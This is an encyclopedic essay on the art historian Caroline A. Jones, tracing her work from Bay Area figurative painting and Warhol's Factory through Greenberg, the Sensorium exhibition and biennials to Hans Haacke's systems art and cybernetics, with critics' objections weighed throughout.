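# Caroline A. Jones: an art historian's path from the artist's studio to cybernetics and artificial intelligence

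## From museum work to Machine in the Studio, 1977 to 1998

Caroline A. Jones (born 1954) is an American art historian, critic and curator who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She writes about modern and contemporary art, especially the technology that artists use to make it and institutions use to show it. She came to artificial intelligence late, after years of studying American artists of the 1960s who worked with machines, assistants and industrial methods. Some artists of that decade took ideas from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and their work led her to the field. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics in 1948. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system uses the results of its last action to correct its next one. In 2019 Jones contributed to *Possible Minds*, a book of essays on AI. Her work also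 deals throughout with modernism, which in art criticism means the view that each art should concentrate on what is unique to its medium, so that painting addresses sight alone. The New York critic Clement Greenberg was its most influential advocate.

### Museums, Stanford and the Bay Area painters

Jones took her first degree at Harvard-Radcliffe in 1977, in visual studies and art history, and then worked in museums for eight years. According to her MIT Architecture faculty biography, *Caroline Jones*, she was at New York's Museum of Modern Art from 1977 to 1983 and then at the Harvard University Art Museums until 1985. She worked in administration and curated exhibitions, and completed two documentary films during those years. She also did graduate work at New York University's Institute of Fine Arts. A Smithsonian press release, *11th Annual Eldredge Prize Awarded for New Interpretation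 of 1960s American Art* (1999), lists an M.F.A. from the institute, but the MIT biography lists no degree from there. She finished her PhD at Stanford in 1992, and by 1997 she was an assistant professor at Boston University, where she also directed the museum studies programme.

The order of these jobs probably matters. Someone who has helped run exhibitions knows how many people it takes to show one artist's work, and Jones repeatedly asks in her books who else was involved.

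Jones's first large subject was a group of Bay Area painters who turned from abstraction to the figure. Around 1950 the dominant avant-garde style in both New York and California was Abstract Expressionism, known for the sweeping gestures of Jackson Pollock and the fields of colour of Mark Rothko. In 1949 David Park, a San Francisco painter, destroyed many of his abstract canvases and began to paint recognisable figures in a deliberately naive manner. Jones's *Bay Area Figurative Art* (1990) follows Park, Elmer Bischoff, Richard Diebenkorn and seven others as they made this change. Their new work was more than a return to an older way of painting. In *Four Women* (1959), as the Anderson Collection at Stanford points out, Park painted the female body with the loose, gestural brushwork of the abstract painters.

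Jones was still a doctoral candidate when she wrote *Bay Area Figurative Art 1950-1965* to accompany an exhibition that the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art opened in December 1989 and that travelled to Washington and Philadelphia the next year. Her publisher describes it as the first study of the movement as a whole and an early example of a break in the formalist "mainstream", formalism being the habit of judging art by line, colour and shape and not by subject. This counts against Greenberg's modernism, because these painters had practised abstraction and left it. The argument is still about style, and Jones turned to labour in her next book.

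### How the studio became a workplace

Jones tried out the ideas in *Machine in the Studio: Constructing the Postwar American Artist* (1996) five years earlier, in an article on Andy Warhol. Historians had often remarked that painters and sculptors of the 1960s wanted a more mechanical look. In *Andy Warhol's "Factory"*, Jones (1991) argued that the look changed because artists had changed how they organised production.

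Jones begins with the image of the artist that the younger artists inherited. Around the Second World War, she argues, Americans pictured the artist as a solitary male genius in his studio, the only witness to a miraculous act of creation. This image made a painting the record of something one man went through alone, so every brushmark counted as evidence and nobody else could touch the canvas. But from early on, the image also included a photographer. The book's second chapter is about films of artists, and Jones's sources for the Warhol article include Hans Namuth's photographs of Pollock at work.

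Frank Stella, who made his name with plain stripe paintings, is her first case of an artist who dropped the role. According to the Smithsonian's summary of the book, Stella cultivated two identities, a humble painter-worker and an executive in a three-piece suit. The two are compatible because a painter who settles the pattern in advance and then fills it in stripe by stripe has divided the job into planning and execution, as a firm does, and can present himself as either planner or worker. Jones titled her chapter on him "Frank Stella, Executive Artist", and in her MIT lecture notes, *Frank Stella and Minimal Art*, she calls him "the Corporate Icon".

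Warhol's division of labour involved other people. He named his studio the Factory, and Jones takes the name seriously because the studio had a rudimentary assembly line and was crowded and sociable, whereas Pollock's was supposed to be silent. Her research for the 1991 article was unusual for an art historian. She interviewed Gerard Malanga, Warhol's assistant, in New York in October 1989, and read *Practical Plant Layout*, a 1955 factory-planning manual, and a 1961 *Time* report on automation and jobs. She concludes that Warhol's role swung between manager and worker, and that the products looked mass-manufactured but still counted as unique works of art.

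Robert Smithson, her last case, gave up the studio altogether. In 1968 he wrote that leaving it freed the artist, to a degree, from "the snares of craft and the bondage of creativity". Two years later he built *Spiral Jetty*, a coil of rock running out into the Great Salt Lake in Utah, which according to MoMA required moving 6,650 tons of earth and rock. In his account on the Holt/Smithson Foundation's *The Spiral Jetty* page, Smithson describes how a front loader scooped basalt and earth from the beach and trucks backed up to a line of stakes to dump it. When the wheels sank in "sticky gumbo mud", the crew lost an afternoon filling one spot. Jones treats this work as an example of the "technological sublime", the awe that people feel before great works of engineering. The term is a counterpart to the "Abstract Expressionist Sublime" of her opening chapter, where the awe centered on one man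 and a canvas.

Jones's conclusion from the three careers contradicts the usual picture of the 1960s. According to the publisher's summary, reproduced by the bookseller Powell's, these artists identified their work with postwar industry and corporate culture rather than taking a countercultural stance, and much of the decade's major art was compelling because it was "mainstream". The summary adds that the darker implications of the work betrayed the artists' anxieties about this identification.

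### Showing industry and working industrially

The book depends on a distinction between works that show industry or look like its products, which Jones calls "iconic", and works that the artist makes by acting industrially, which she calls "performative". She uses both words in her notes for a lecture on Pop art, *Warhol's 'Factory,' Pop Art, and another kind of Industrial Aesthetic* (2010), where she lists what Pop shared with Minimalism, the abstract sculpture and painting of plain repeated units. She labels their hard-edged, graphic look "iconic" and their "trope of industrial production" "performative".

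Warhol's *Red Jackie* (1964) separates the two. It is a portrait of Jackie Kennedy on a bright red ground, with pink skin, red lips and turquoise eyeshadow and earrings. Nothing in it depicts a factory or a product, but it was made by an industrial method, photographic silkscreen. The Andy Warhol Museum says Warhol took up this commercial process in 1962 because it let him reproduce borrowed images easily. The printer coats a fine mesh with a light-sensitive emulsion, then exposes it through a film positive of the photograph. The emulsion hardens and seals the mesh, except where the dark parts of the picture block the light. The printer washes out the soft emulsion and drags ink across the screen with a rubber blade, and the ink passes only through the open areas. Different people can print much the same face this way, on one canvas after another. According to the Digital Public Library of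 America, Warhol often had assistants make the prints.

By contrast, Warhol sketched *Coca-Cola [2]* (1961) and then painted it by hand, according to The Andy Warhol Museum, though its subject is industrial, a mass-produced drink with a trademark. The older observation about a "mechanized look" fits the Coke bottle well but leaves out most of what is new in the portrait. It doesn't fit *Spiral Jetty* at all, since a heap of black rocks in a lake looks like neither a machine nor a machine's product. The best argument for Jones's shift from how art looks to how it is made is that it lets her put Warhol and Smithson in one history, though their works look so different.

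She soon built an exhibition on much the same division. *Painting Machines*, at the Boston University Art Gallery in late 1997, showed eight artists. Four depicted machines, and the other four, including Rebecca Horn and Rosemarie Trockel, built machines that made art. "We alternately look to them for salvation and fear them as agents of destruction," Jones said of machines in BU Bridge's *Painting Machines at BU Art Gallery* (1997). According to the catalogue summary held by Wellesley College, the art-making machines mock the tradition of artistic "genius", which forbids artists to use technology yet imitates technology's power.

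### The prize and the objections

In 1999 the Smithsonian gave *Machine in the Studio* its $2,000 Charles C. Eldredge Prize for scholarship in American art. The three jurors called the book "a very different and potentially very productive re-reading" of a critical period. Serge Guilbaut, a historian of Abstract Expressionism, wrote in *Bookforum* that it was one of the best books he had read on the period.

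Later scholars have disputed the book's argument, mostly its last step. Davidts and Paice (2009), in *The Fall of the Studio*, call Jones's book groundbreaking but question the "post-studio" story that its Smithson chapter helps to tell. They argue that artists who supposedly abandoned the studio never got as far from it as the artists or their admirers claimed. Smithson never used the term "post-studio" in his writings. Jones had written that he "aspired to become the first post-studio artist", but Davidts and Paice note that she concedes neither that word nor "post-modern" was yet common in his vocabulary. Her chapter is titled "Post-Studio/Postmodern", and the view of Smithson as postmodern is also disputed. A reviewer in caa.reviews, discussing another scholar's book on Smithson, calls the critic Craig Owens's postmodernist reading of him "utterly mistaken".

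The objection applies to the label, since Smithson also worked indoors at a table, splicing footage of the construction of *Spiral Jetty* with maps, photographs and museum imagery to make a film. But the book's thesis does not require the studio to disappear. Stella and Warhol both kept theirs, and Jones has to show that the work done there changed in kind. When she returned to the subject in a public lecture at MCA Chicago, *Trajectories of the Studio after the Factory*, the museum described it as an account of tape recorders, film cameras and reproduction machines entering the studio, which suggests that artists still had studios.

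A more serious doubt is whether the Abstract Expressionists were ever as solitary as Jones's starting point implies. A 2011 paper on the MoMA website describes painters who visited one another's studios and, from 1949, shared a loft at 39 East Eighth Street, where they met several nights a week and called themselves The Club. If that is right, Jones compares an image from the 1940s with a practice from the 1960s, which exaggerates the contrast. She has a partial defence. She calls the solitary genius a "topos", a stock theme, so she is describing what people believed, and the same paper quotes Willem de Kooning insisting that he did not need a movement. Socialising with other painters is also different from letting them paint your pictures, so her claim about a change in who did the work still holds, though artists probably became more sociable to a lesser degree than her account suggests.

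Politics also complicates Jones's claim. Julia Bryan-Wilson's *Art Workers* (2009), according to the Russian Art Archive Network's summary, is about American artists and critics of the late 1960s and early 1970s who called themselves workers in response to the turbulence of the Vietnam War. Two of her four main figures, Carl Andre and Robert Morris, also appear in Jones's lecture notes under the industrial aesthetic. So metal plates that seem to embrace industry can come from an artist with a grievance against it. According to caa.reviews, Bryan-Wilson thinks Andre's metal both evokes industrial manufacturing and revokes its terms. Jones's argument allows for some of this, since she finds anxiety in her artists and sees both Stella and Warhol as workers as well as bosses. But three careers are a narrow basis for a claim about a decade, and "identified with industry" describes Warhol in 1964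 much better than the art world of 1970.

### Picturing Science, Producing Art

The Warhol article had already borrowed from the history of science, citing Steven Shapin on solitude among seventeenth-century English scientists and Peter Galison, a historian of physics, on how experiments end. In 1998 Jones, Galison and Amy Slaton published *Picturing Science, Producing Art*, a collection of nineteen essays on what art and science share as ways of making images and producing knowledge. The editors asked about "the conditions under which objects become visible in culture" as art or as science, an approach that treats the border between the two as something with a history rather than something to define again.

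In his essay, Galison studied the pictures in scientific atlases and found that the standard of an objective picture had changed along with the person trusted to make it. The ideal maker was first a genius who could see the essential form behind imperfect specimens, then a manufacturer whose ideal was a mechanical image, and then a trained expert whose judgment was needed to find the data in the picture. The first two stages closely resemble Jones's account of the studio, in which a genius gives way to a factory.

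Jones's own contribution was about Francis Picabia, the French painter who drew people as machine parts. Doctors had blamed Picabia's persistent neurasthenia, a diagnosis of nervous exhaustion, on a sexual disorder, and told him to channel his supposed reproductive and electrical energies properly. Jones argues that his line drawings depict this medical view of the body but also undermine it by mixing male and female parts.

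Reviewers admired individual essays but had doubts about the collection as a whole. David Topper, writing for *Leonardo*, found that most contributors stayed on the art side or the science side "with at most a nod given the other way". Jonathan Gilmore, in caa.reviews, argued that the editors assumed an artist who takes up something scientists also study is thereby expressing the science of the day, which left "a forced fit" between the two histories. This criticism doesn't apply to Jones's Picabia essay, because a diagnosis connects the painter directly to the medicine. Gilmore thought David Freedberg's essay on bees in seventeenth-century Rome did face the problem. It describes how accurate new engravings of bees, prepared for the Barberini pope, threatened the symbolic meanings that the pope's eulogists had given the insect. In Gilmore's view, the essay succeeds by treating art and science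 as separate domains, which the editors had set out to avoid.

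## The senses and the exhibition: Eyesight Alone, Sensorium and The Global Work of Art, 2005 to 2016

Jones taught at Boston University for ten years and then moved to MIT. *Bilder, Bücher, Bildung*, her report on a fellowship year in Berlin, dates the new job to the autumn of 2002 and gives her rank as associate professor. She joined the History, Theory and Criticism section, a group of art and architecture historians within the Department of Architecture. Its doctoral students can write papers of 50 to 75 pages, and Jones comments on every draft, according to a profile by MIT Architecture.

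She has taught contemporary art and theory there. An undated biography says she "taught in and/or directed" the section for fifteen years, so she evidently ran it for part of that time. LittleSis, a database of institutional ties, lists her as project lead of MIT's Transmedia Storytelling Initiative, which started in 2019 and covers storytelling in media from film to augmented reality. She is now a professor in the section and, according to MIT Architecture, has been Associate Dean for Strategic Initiatives.

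### Greenberg and the isolated eye

Jones's first book from MIT was about Greenberg, whom she had interviewed in 1986 and 1987 as a graduate student. Greenberg argued that modernist painters should drop the illusion of depth, which belongs to sculpture, and narrative, which belongs to literature, leaving only colour on a flat surface. Critics call this reliance on sight "opticality". By this standard, a viewer who thinks about the arm that threw Pollock's paint, or wants to touch its crust, is not attending to the painting itself.

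In *Eyesight Alone*, Jones (2005) calls the book "more or less neutral" in the old quarrel over whether Greenberg was right. She wants to know why people found him so persuasive. She starts her answer with Greenberg himself, who she thinks was trying to become someone who could make sense of life in a modern city. Looking at art was his most efficient way to do this, and through his criticism he offered readers the same training.

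They wanted it, she argues, because modern life was already training their senses in a similar way. She calls this wider process the bureaucratization of the senses. Jones thinks that modern states and businesses split perception into "compartmentalized units" that they could manage or sell to one at a time, much as a bureaucracy divides its work among specialist departments.

One of her examples is high-fidelity audio, which delivers an orchestra to the ears alone, without the hall, the players or the rest of the audience. According to Berkshire Fine Arts' *Sensorium at MIT List Visual Arts Center* (2007), her later essay adds products that make people odourless, as well as clear, calorie-free drinks that taste of exotic fruit. In each case a manufacturer has singled out one sense, either to stimulate it or to leave it without stimulus.

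Jones draws a parallel between Greenberg's criticism and the positivist philosophy of his time, according to the publisher's description that Synapse Social reproduces. Positivists held that knowledge must rest on observation. Some proposed building science from "protocol" statements, each recording one observation, such as a patch of red at a certain place and time. Greenberg's ideal viewer similarly sets aside memory, story and touch to report what the eye receives. This made abstract art easier to accept. In Jones's account, Greenberg replaced "chaos, madness, or spirituality" with "a positivist abstraction" that anyone could learn to see.

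Much of her evidence is biographical. At nineteen Greenberg began writing to a college friend, Harold Lazarus, about debauchery, nightmares and fantasies of killing his mother. Jones treats his later demand for pure, disembodied looking as a way of controlling that turbulence. She also puts great weight on the clerking job he took with the customs service in 1937, calling it "the pivot and the hinge" between the unformed young man and the critic.

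Better evidence is a mistake Greenberg made in 1943, when he reviewed Mondrian's *Broadway Boogie-Woogie* and described orange and purple in it. The painting contains neither, because Mondrian had restricted himself to the primary colours. Jones comments that Greenberg had not read enough to know "what it was he could not possibly be seeing". If a critic has to read about Mondrian before he can see a Mondrian accurately, he is not relying on eyesight alone. Daniel Siedell, a curator who reviewed the book for caa.reviews, thought Jones's observation significant and added that Greenberg revised his old reviews when he collected them in *Art and Culture* (1961). To Siedell, the revisions suggest that Greenberg cared at least as much about narrative and language as about the intuitive visual experience he promoted.

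Two long chapters on Pollock apply the theory to his relationship with Greenberg. Greenberg gave Pollock a voice through his writing and got paintings to look at in return. Lee Krasner, a painter and Pollock's wife, connected the two men. Janet Sobel had made dripped paintings before Pollock did, and Greenberg dismissed her in a 1946 review.

### Did the customs office make the critic?

Jones's argument is weakest where it moves from one critic to a whole society. Lane Relyea, an art theorist at Northwestern University, objected in *Clem Everlasting*, published in X-TRA, that she never shows how Greenberg's criticism served bureaucracy. Jones writes that Greenberg's civil-service habits "resonated" with larger practices for organising consumers and medical patients, and Relyea replies that the word "substitutes for explanation". He has a point, since many Americans worked as clerks in 1937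 without concluding that painting is for the eyes alone.

Relyea also has evidence that points the other way. In 1942, five years after he started at the customs office, Greenberg warned against "surrendering the totality of oneself to a professional role". In the later 1940s he promoted a modern style that would join painting and sculpture to architecture and furniture, which conflicts with the idea that he wanted to seal each art off. Relyea dates Greenberg's rigidity to the late 1950s, when university art historians were about to adopt him. He also notes that Jones, who severely criticises the Mondrian error, misdates Jasper Johns's *Flag*.

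Jones can answer part of this. Her claim is as much about Greenberg's readers as about Greenberg. She argues that people whose senses were already used to separation had an "appetite" for his formalism, which could be true even if the customs job had no effect on him. She also supplies the missing detail when she looks closely at particular paintings, and Relyea himself admires her chapter-long reading of Pollock's *Mural* (1943).

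But Jones needs evidence of whose appetite she is describing. When she writes of "our appetite", Siedell takes her to mean art history graduate students from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, and he doubts that Greenberg's "modern subject" had much authority outside the seminar room. He also complains that she almost ignores Harold Rosenberg, the rival critic who popularised the term "action painting". This omission weakens her argument more than it might seem to, because Rosenberg wrote about the painter's bodily act, and his *The Tradition of the New* (1959) attracted enough attention to spur Greenberg into publishing *Art and Culture*. If mid-century readers wanted their senses kept apart, it is odd that so many of them also wanted to read Rosenberg. The book makes a good case that Greenberg's "pure" seeing was learned, and learned partly from words. Its case that bureaucracy explains his success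 is much weaker, and that explanation probably fits the universities better than the country as a whole.

### Smell, sound and touch at the List

The last chapter of *Eyesight Alone* is "The Modernist Sensorium". A sensorium is all of a person's senses taken together, as culture and technology shape them. Jones reworked the chapter as the main essay for *Sensorium*, an exhibition about technology and the senses at MIT's List Visual Arts Center. The gallery showed it in two parts, from October to December 2006 and from February to April 2007.

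Sources differ about Jones's role in *Sensorium*. The MIT List Visual Arts Center's press release, *Sensorium* (2006), names four curators (Bill Arning, Jane Farver, Yuko Hasegawa and Marjory Jacobson) and lists Jones as editor of the 260-page book, which the gallery published with the MIT Press. Berkshire Fine Arts counts her as a fifth curator, and MIT's biography, *Caroline A. Jones*, includes the show among those she worked on as a curator. The book's front matter agrees with the press release, so it is safest to say that the four curators chose the art and Jones supplied the theory. She also moderated a two-and-a-half-hour panel discussion.

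Her essay starts from the separation of the senses and then makes an argument that *Eyesight Alone* had not needed. Jones rejects the conclusion that people should switch off their devices and recover some natural, whole way of perceiving. According to Bidoun's *Sensorium*, she sees no "escape from technological mediation", because the body is itself an apparatus that mediates between a person and the world. Noses and ears also select and transform what reaches them. She therefore asks how a given technology rearranges the senses, and who controls the arrangement.

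Sissel Tolaas, a Norwegian artist in Berlin who works with scent, made the work that best fits the essay. For *The FEAR of smell—the smell of FEAR*, she chemically reproduced the body odours of men who had experienced profound fear. Farver (2007) explains in *Sensorium* that Tolaas then sealed the scents in microscopic capsules and mixed them into white paint. Each section of painted wall stood for one man. When a visitor rubbed the wall, it released the scent, and the visitor's hand left a mark.

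A visitor who only looked would have seen a nearly empty white room, much like any modern gallery between exhibitions. Opticality cannot account for the work, because its content was in the paint but not in the paint's appearance. The work also reversed the usual order of the senses in a museum, because the marks that gradually became visible were a by-product of touching and smelling. Farver told the panel's audience that none of the other artists had wanted to show next to it, which suggests how easily smell spreads from one work to another.

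Natascha Sadr Haghighian replaced the eyepiece of an old MIT microscope with a small speaker, so that a visitor who bent down to look had to listen instead. A computerised voice recited the lyrics of "Every Breath You Take", The Police's song about watching someone constantly. Haghighian took the idea from an essay on the biologist's gaze by Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian of science at MIT. The swap is funny and quick to grasp, though Bidoun's reviewer, Jacob Proctor, thought it revealed more about the song than about science.

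Bruce Nauman's video was more closely connected to Jones's earlier work on the studio. He left an infrared camera running in his own studio at night to record what happened while he was away. Very little happened, and the reviewer for Berkshire Fine Arts found that a passing insect counted as a major event.

The exhibition did not always live up to the essay. Mathieu Briand built a spaceship entrance modelled on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with camera helmets that let visitors switch to one another's views. Berkshire Fine Arts reported that the helmets mostly didn't work and that attendants were rough with people who tried them on. Proctor found the second part "not, in the end, a particularly sensuous exhibition" and thought that the theory had overloaded a small number of recent works. Less than a third of the book discusses the art on show. Most of it consists of short texts by scholars and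 writers, arranged alphabetically from "Air" to "Zoon", with Norbert Wiener under "Control". Proctor's complaint is reasonable, but it concerns the half of the show that followed two works nobody seems to have called dry: Tolaas's walls and Ryoji Ikeda's *Spectra II*, a dark 100-foot corridor of strobe lights, lasers and high-pitched sound.

MIT also credits Jones as a curator of *Video Trajectories*, at the same gallery in 2007-08, and of *Hans Haacke 1967* there in 2011.

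### From the world's fair to the biennial

Jones's next book, *The Global Work of Art*, was about exhibitions that claim to bring together the whole world. She had begun the project before she came to MIT. In February 2002 she gave a talk on "icons of the global" at the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, the research institute where she spent her fellowship year. The book came out at the end of 2016, with 2017 as its publication date.

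Jones traces today's art biennials, the large international exhibitions that cities stage every two years, back to the world's fairs of the nineteenth century. In *Caroline A. Jones, The Global Work of Art*, Bruce (2018) explains that the fairs' organisers conceived them as the world in miniature. Visitors could walk past the products of one nation after another and leave feeling that they had surveyed the globe. Jones calls this "the world as picture", a phrase she borrows from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. A viewer stands outside a picture and takes it in by sight, so the fair turned sight, the sense Greenberg favoured, into a way of knowing other countries.

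Her example from London's Great Exhibition of 1851 is *The Greek Slave*, a marble nude of a chained captive by the American sculptor Hiram Powers. It was already an international sensation when it reached London. For Jones, it shows that when people encounter a work in person far from where it was made, the difference between the two places becomes part of what they see. In this case, the statue of an enslaved Greek woman was sent by the United States, which still held millions of people in slavery.

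The biennials took over the fairs' international public and their national displays, but unlike the fairs they recur, so they keep an audience that learns what to expect. Jones calls the result "biennial culture". Because visitors travel to biennials, artists and curators have an incentive to offer something that a reproduction can't replace. She thinks this helped to move art from objects towards experiences. Artists also had a critical motive, because they had come to distrust the world as picture. They responded with what she calls strategies of blindness, works that a person can't master by looking and has to know through several senses at once.

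Jones gives most attention to São Paulo, which opened its biennial in 1951. At the early editions, according to Bruce, Brazilian artists used geometric abstraction both to stress their Brazilian roots and "to eradicate signs of difference". Lygia Clark and Hélio Oiticica then used geometry differently. Clark made hinged metal sculptures for people to fold with their hands, and Oiticica made capes for people to wear and dance in, so the wearer could not survey the work from outside. Jones groups such work under "tactics of the trans". She prefers "trans" to "international" because it suggests crossing between places without belonging to a single centre.

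Jones sees the same thing at the Venice Biennale of 2003, where Santiago Sierra bricked up the front of the Spanish pavilion and had guards at the back admit only people with Spanish papers. Most visitors therefore experienced a border by being kept out. This is what Jones means when she writes that art should make people aware of "our enmeshment in situations". She uses "globalism" only for this kind of critical response by artists, as distinct from globalisation, the economic and technological process they are responding to.

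Bruce admires the book, especially on São Paulo, but raises two doubts. The first is about the history. She thinks Jones makes the development from fairs to biennials seem too inevitable, and cites Rafal Niemojewski, who instead traces the contemporary biennial to Havana and its postcolonial politics. The disagreement was evidently friendly, since Niemojewski, as director of the Biennial Foundation, introduced Jones at the New York launch. The two accounts are also largely compatible. Havana's biennial dates only from the 1980s, long after Venice and São Paulo had established the format, so it can explain a change in the purpose of biennials but not their origin.

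The other doubt is harder to answer. "Art's workings should always leave us with work to do," Jones writes, but Bruce points out that nothing guarantees visitors will do it, especially if a work is very conceptual. Presumably only some of the people Sierra's guards turned away thought about nationality. Jones works from archives and the art itself, which are good evidence of what artists intended but reveal little about how visitors responded. The contrast between picture and experience is also less sharp than she needs it to be. Fairs were hot, loud and crowded, and her own account of *The Greek Slave* depends on people having stood in front of it.

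In 2016 Jones also published *Experience: Culture, Cognition, and the Common Sense*, which she edited with David Mather and Rebecca Uchill. The contributors include artists, philosophers, anthropologists and neuroscientists. The subtitle probably plays on Aristotle's meaning of "common sense", the capacity that combines what the separate senses perceive, so that a person perceives one thing that is both white and sweet. This is close to the reverse of bureaucratization, and it fits Jones's other work from these years. She rejects the idea that anyone perceives as a detached eye, because the critic's reading and nerves affect how he sees the Mondrian, and the visitor's passport affects how they experience the Spanish pavilion.

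## Systems art, cybernetics and symbiosis, 2011 to the present

Systems art, made since the 1960s, takes as its subject a working process, such as evaporation or water purification, rather than a finished object. A chance conversation led Jones to exhibit it. In 2008 Jane Farver, who directed the List Visual Arts Center, told the German artist Hans Haacke how much she had liked *Wide White Flow*, his installation of white fabric and electric fans. Haacke replied that he had first shown it at MIT in 1967, which neither Farver nor Jones had known. Jones recalls in *Reinstallation and the Real* (The Brooklyn Rail, 2013) that they decided to restage the whole 1967 exhibition.

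The exhibition *Hans Haacke 1967* ran from 21 October to 31 December 2011, according to the MIT List Visual Arts Center's brochure of the same name (2011). Some accounts date it to 2013, probably because Jones published her essay about it that year.

MIT had kept no checklist of the 1967 exhibition, and the original gallery was gone. Jones worked from reports in the student newspaper and a slim folder of photographs in Haacke's filing cabinet. She found that *Grass Grows*, a pile of earth and germinating seeds that historians had dated to 1969, had been at MIT in 1967, and that the work known as *Condensation Cube* had appeared there as *Weather Cube*. Visitors in 1967 had picked up some of the boxes and set the fluids moving, but the gallery did not allow this in 2011.

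### A box with a hole in it

The cube is a clear plexiglass box with about an inch of water in the bottom. MOCA's *Condensation Cube* describes a version that measures a foot on each side. Warmth and light from the gallery evaporate some of the water until the air inside can hold no more vapour. The vapour condenses into droplets where the walls are cooler than the air, and the droplets grow, merge and run back down. The pattern keeps changing without anyone's intervention.

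Haacke wanted that independence from people. The sculptor and critic Jack Burnham had introduced him to the writings of Wiener and of Ludwig von Bertalanffy, a biologist who helped found systems theory, the general study of how the parts of an organised whole affect one another. Jones (2018), in *A Common Sense*, a conversation published by the website Edge, says that Haacke thought of the plexiglass as a perfect box around an autonomous system. But "the box will not hold," she says, because he had to drill a tiny hole in the top so that humidity and temperature could equalise with the room.

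Jones criticises the "black box", a component that engineers describe only by what goes in and what comes out. She complains that people who draw such diagrams seldom ask how the box came to be where it is. Whoever draws it decides what belongs to the system and what is a disturbance. A warm visitor leaning over the cube is interfering with the system if its boundary is the plexiglass, but is a source of heat like the lamps if the boundary is the gallery wall. Jones accepts that nobody can analyse anything without drawing a boundary somewhere, but she objects to "the arrogance that the black box describes the universe."

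The hole is weaker evidence than Jones suggests. The architectural historian Mark Jarzombek, in a 2005 article quoted on MAAT's *Condensation Cube*, says it is at the bottom, covered with clear tape, and is used to drain the water when the cube is not on display. Haacke made more than one version, so Jones's and Jarzombek's descriptions may both be accurate. But if Jones means that condensation would stop without an open hole, she is wrong, because the cycle needs heat, not air, to cross the walls. Her larger argument still holds, because plexiglass lets heat and light through even without a hole, and Jarzombek also says that a crowd standing too close would upset the climate inside.

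Jones says that Haacke "hadn't gotten to that point" of including the visitor's body heat, but he may have understood this earlier than she allows. The MIT List Visual Arts Center brochure quotes him as saying in 1967 that he wanted a whole system to "communicate physically with the environment".

### The early Haacke and the later one

Haacke took on a much larger system in 1972, when he built *Rhinewater Purification Plant* in a museum in Krefeld, Germany. He brought in filthy water in large bottles and ran it through carbon filters into a tank of live fish. The water then flowed into the garden behind the building. The catalogue included a map of the places along the Rhine where untreated sewage entered the river. Jones sees this as the first work in which Haacke put human beings directly into a natural system, as the cause of the damage and as the builders of a machine to repair it.

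Jones thinks that until about 1967 Haacke was using systems theory to turn attention away from people altogether. He then marched against the Vietnam War, co-founded the Art Workers' Coalition and took up institutional critique, art that investigates museums and the money and power behind them. Jones wants historians to distinguish between the two phases, and she admits that her own desire as a historian for "the cool aesthetic of his anti-humanism" shaped the 2011 show.

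Jones reports in The Brooklyn Rail that Haacke "gently" disagreed. He preferred to emphasize his exposures of civic and corporate corruption, and he had come to think systems theory was tarnished by its links to military cybernetics. He likes to see his early work as a prehistory of his later work.

The record supports Haacke more than Jones concedes. In 1971 the Guggenheim Museum cancelled his retrospective after he refused to withdraw a piece about a Manhattan landlord's property, whose title includes the phrase "a Real-Time Social System". Discussing his poll of visitors to the Museum of Modern Art in *An Interview with Hans Haacke* (Haacke and Siegel, 1971), he called real-time systems "double agents" because they can pass as art and still operate normally. He was using the vocabulary of the cube for political work. For *Der Bevölkerung* ("To the Population", 2000), made for the German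 parliament, he asked members to bring soil from home and left whatever was in it to grow, combining the approach of *Grass Grows* with institutional critique.

Haacke kept much of his method but changed his subject. Viewers have nothing to do with the water in the cube, whereas the museum poll needs voters. Kathleen MacQueen, whose review Highlike reposted, also found the 1967 works "far removed" from economic and political conflict.

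Jones's explanation for the early coldness is weaker. She believes Haacke distrusted humanism because he had grown up where the Nazis used German high culture as cover for terror. She calls this her "intuition" and says he never said so in writing. Haacke told The Brooklyn Rail (2019) that he witnessed the war as a child and came to understand it only as a teenager in the 1950s. That confirms the background, but plenty of Germans his age learned the same facts and became humanists. Her best evidence is a remark Haacke made to Burnham, who had brought up Thoreau. As she recalls, Haacke wanted nothing to do with nineteenth-century nature writing and said he was thinking about plastics, "or something like that".

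### Left and right cybernetics

Haacke gave up on systems theory because of its military connections. Jones thinks part of it is worth saving, and in *A Common Sense* she divides cybernetics into right and left to show which part. The right consists of people "beholden to the military industrial complex, sometimes very unhappily". The word "left" is partly a pun, since this is the cybernetics that was "left" behind. The left includes the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, the physicist and writer Fritjof Capra, and what the historian David Kaiser calls the hippie physicists, who had theories but no giant laboratory.

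Jones calls this division "inadequate", and her examples show why. Bateson and the anthropologist Margaret Mead were, she says, "complete cold warriors" who helped MoMA plan exhibitions to lead Americans away from communism, yet they also inspired hippies and radicals. Wiener is hard to place too. He counts as right-wing mainly because he stayed inside the institution, but by Jones's account he was so distressed by Hiroshima that he swore to MIT's president never to do war work again, a plainer refusal than any she reports of Bateson.

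The labels describe ideas better than they describe people. Jones draws on Bateson's idea that the mind extends beyond the skull. His well-known example was a blind man with a stick. It is hard to say whether the man's self ends at his hand, at the handle or at the tip on the pavement. The cube raises the same problem with water instead of a person.

Jones takes the phrase "cybernetics of cybernetics" from Mead. It refers to the step at which someone studying a system has to count themselves as part of it, which the physicist Heinz von Foerster did much to develop. In *Symbiontics* (The Brooklyn Rail, 2020), Jones gives the example of a mountaintop observatory that runs on coal power. Its emissions alter the air the astronomers look through, and vibration from its gears can distort the data. Astronomers who leave the observatory out of their analysis may misread the sky. An engineer in a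 weapons laboratory would have the same reason to correct for such effects, so the argument is not left-wing.

### What a tick can smell

Jones's other source from biology is Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each creature lives in an *Umwelt*, a surrounding world made up of what it can sense and act on. His classic example is the tick, which may wait on a twig for years (eighteen in Jones's telling), sensing almost nothing in the forest. When a passing mammal gives off butyric acid, the tick lets go, lands on something warm, looks for bare skin and eats the only meal of its life, then breeds and lays eggs. The mammal doesn't know that it sent a signal or what it is like to receive it.

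This appeals to Jones, who studies the senses, because it treats human perception as one arrangement among many. It also frustrates her because, if the worlds of the tick, the walker and the seagull never meet, people can't learn anything about another species' life from the inside. She is interested in "symbiosis and interpenetration", and points to research on whether gut bacteria affect mood.

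Jones treats symbiosis, a physical relationship, as if it answered Uexküll's claim about experience. The tick and the walker are directly connected through blood, yet neither experiences the other's world. Bacteria in someone's gut could likewise affect how that person feels without giving them any sense of a bacterium's world. Jones also says that bacteria outweigh the body's own cells, but they make up well under one per cent of a person's weight.

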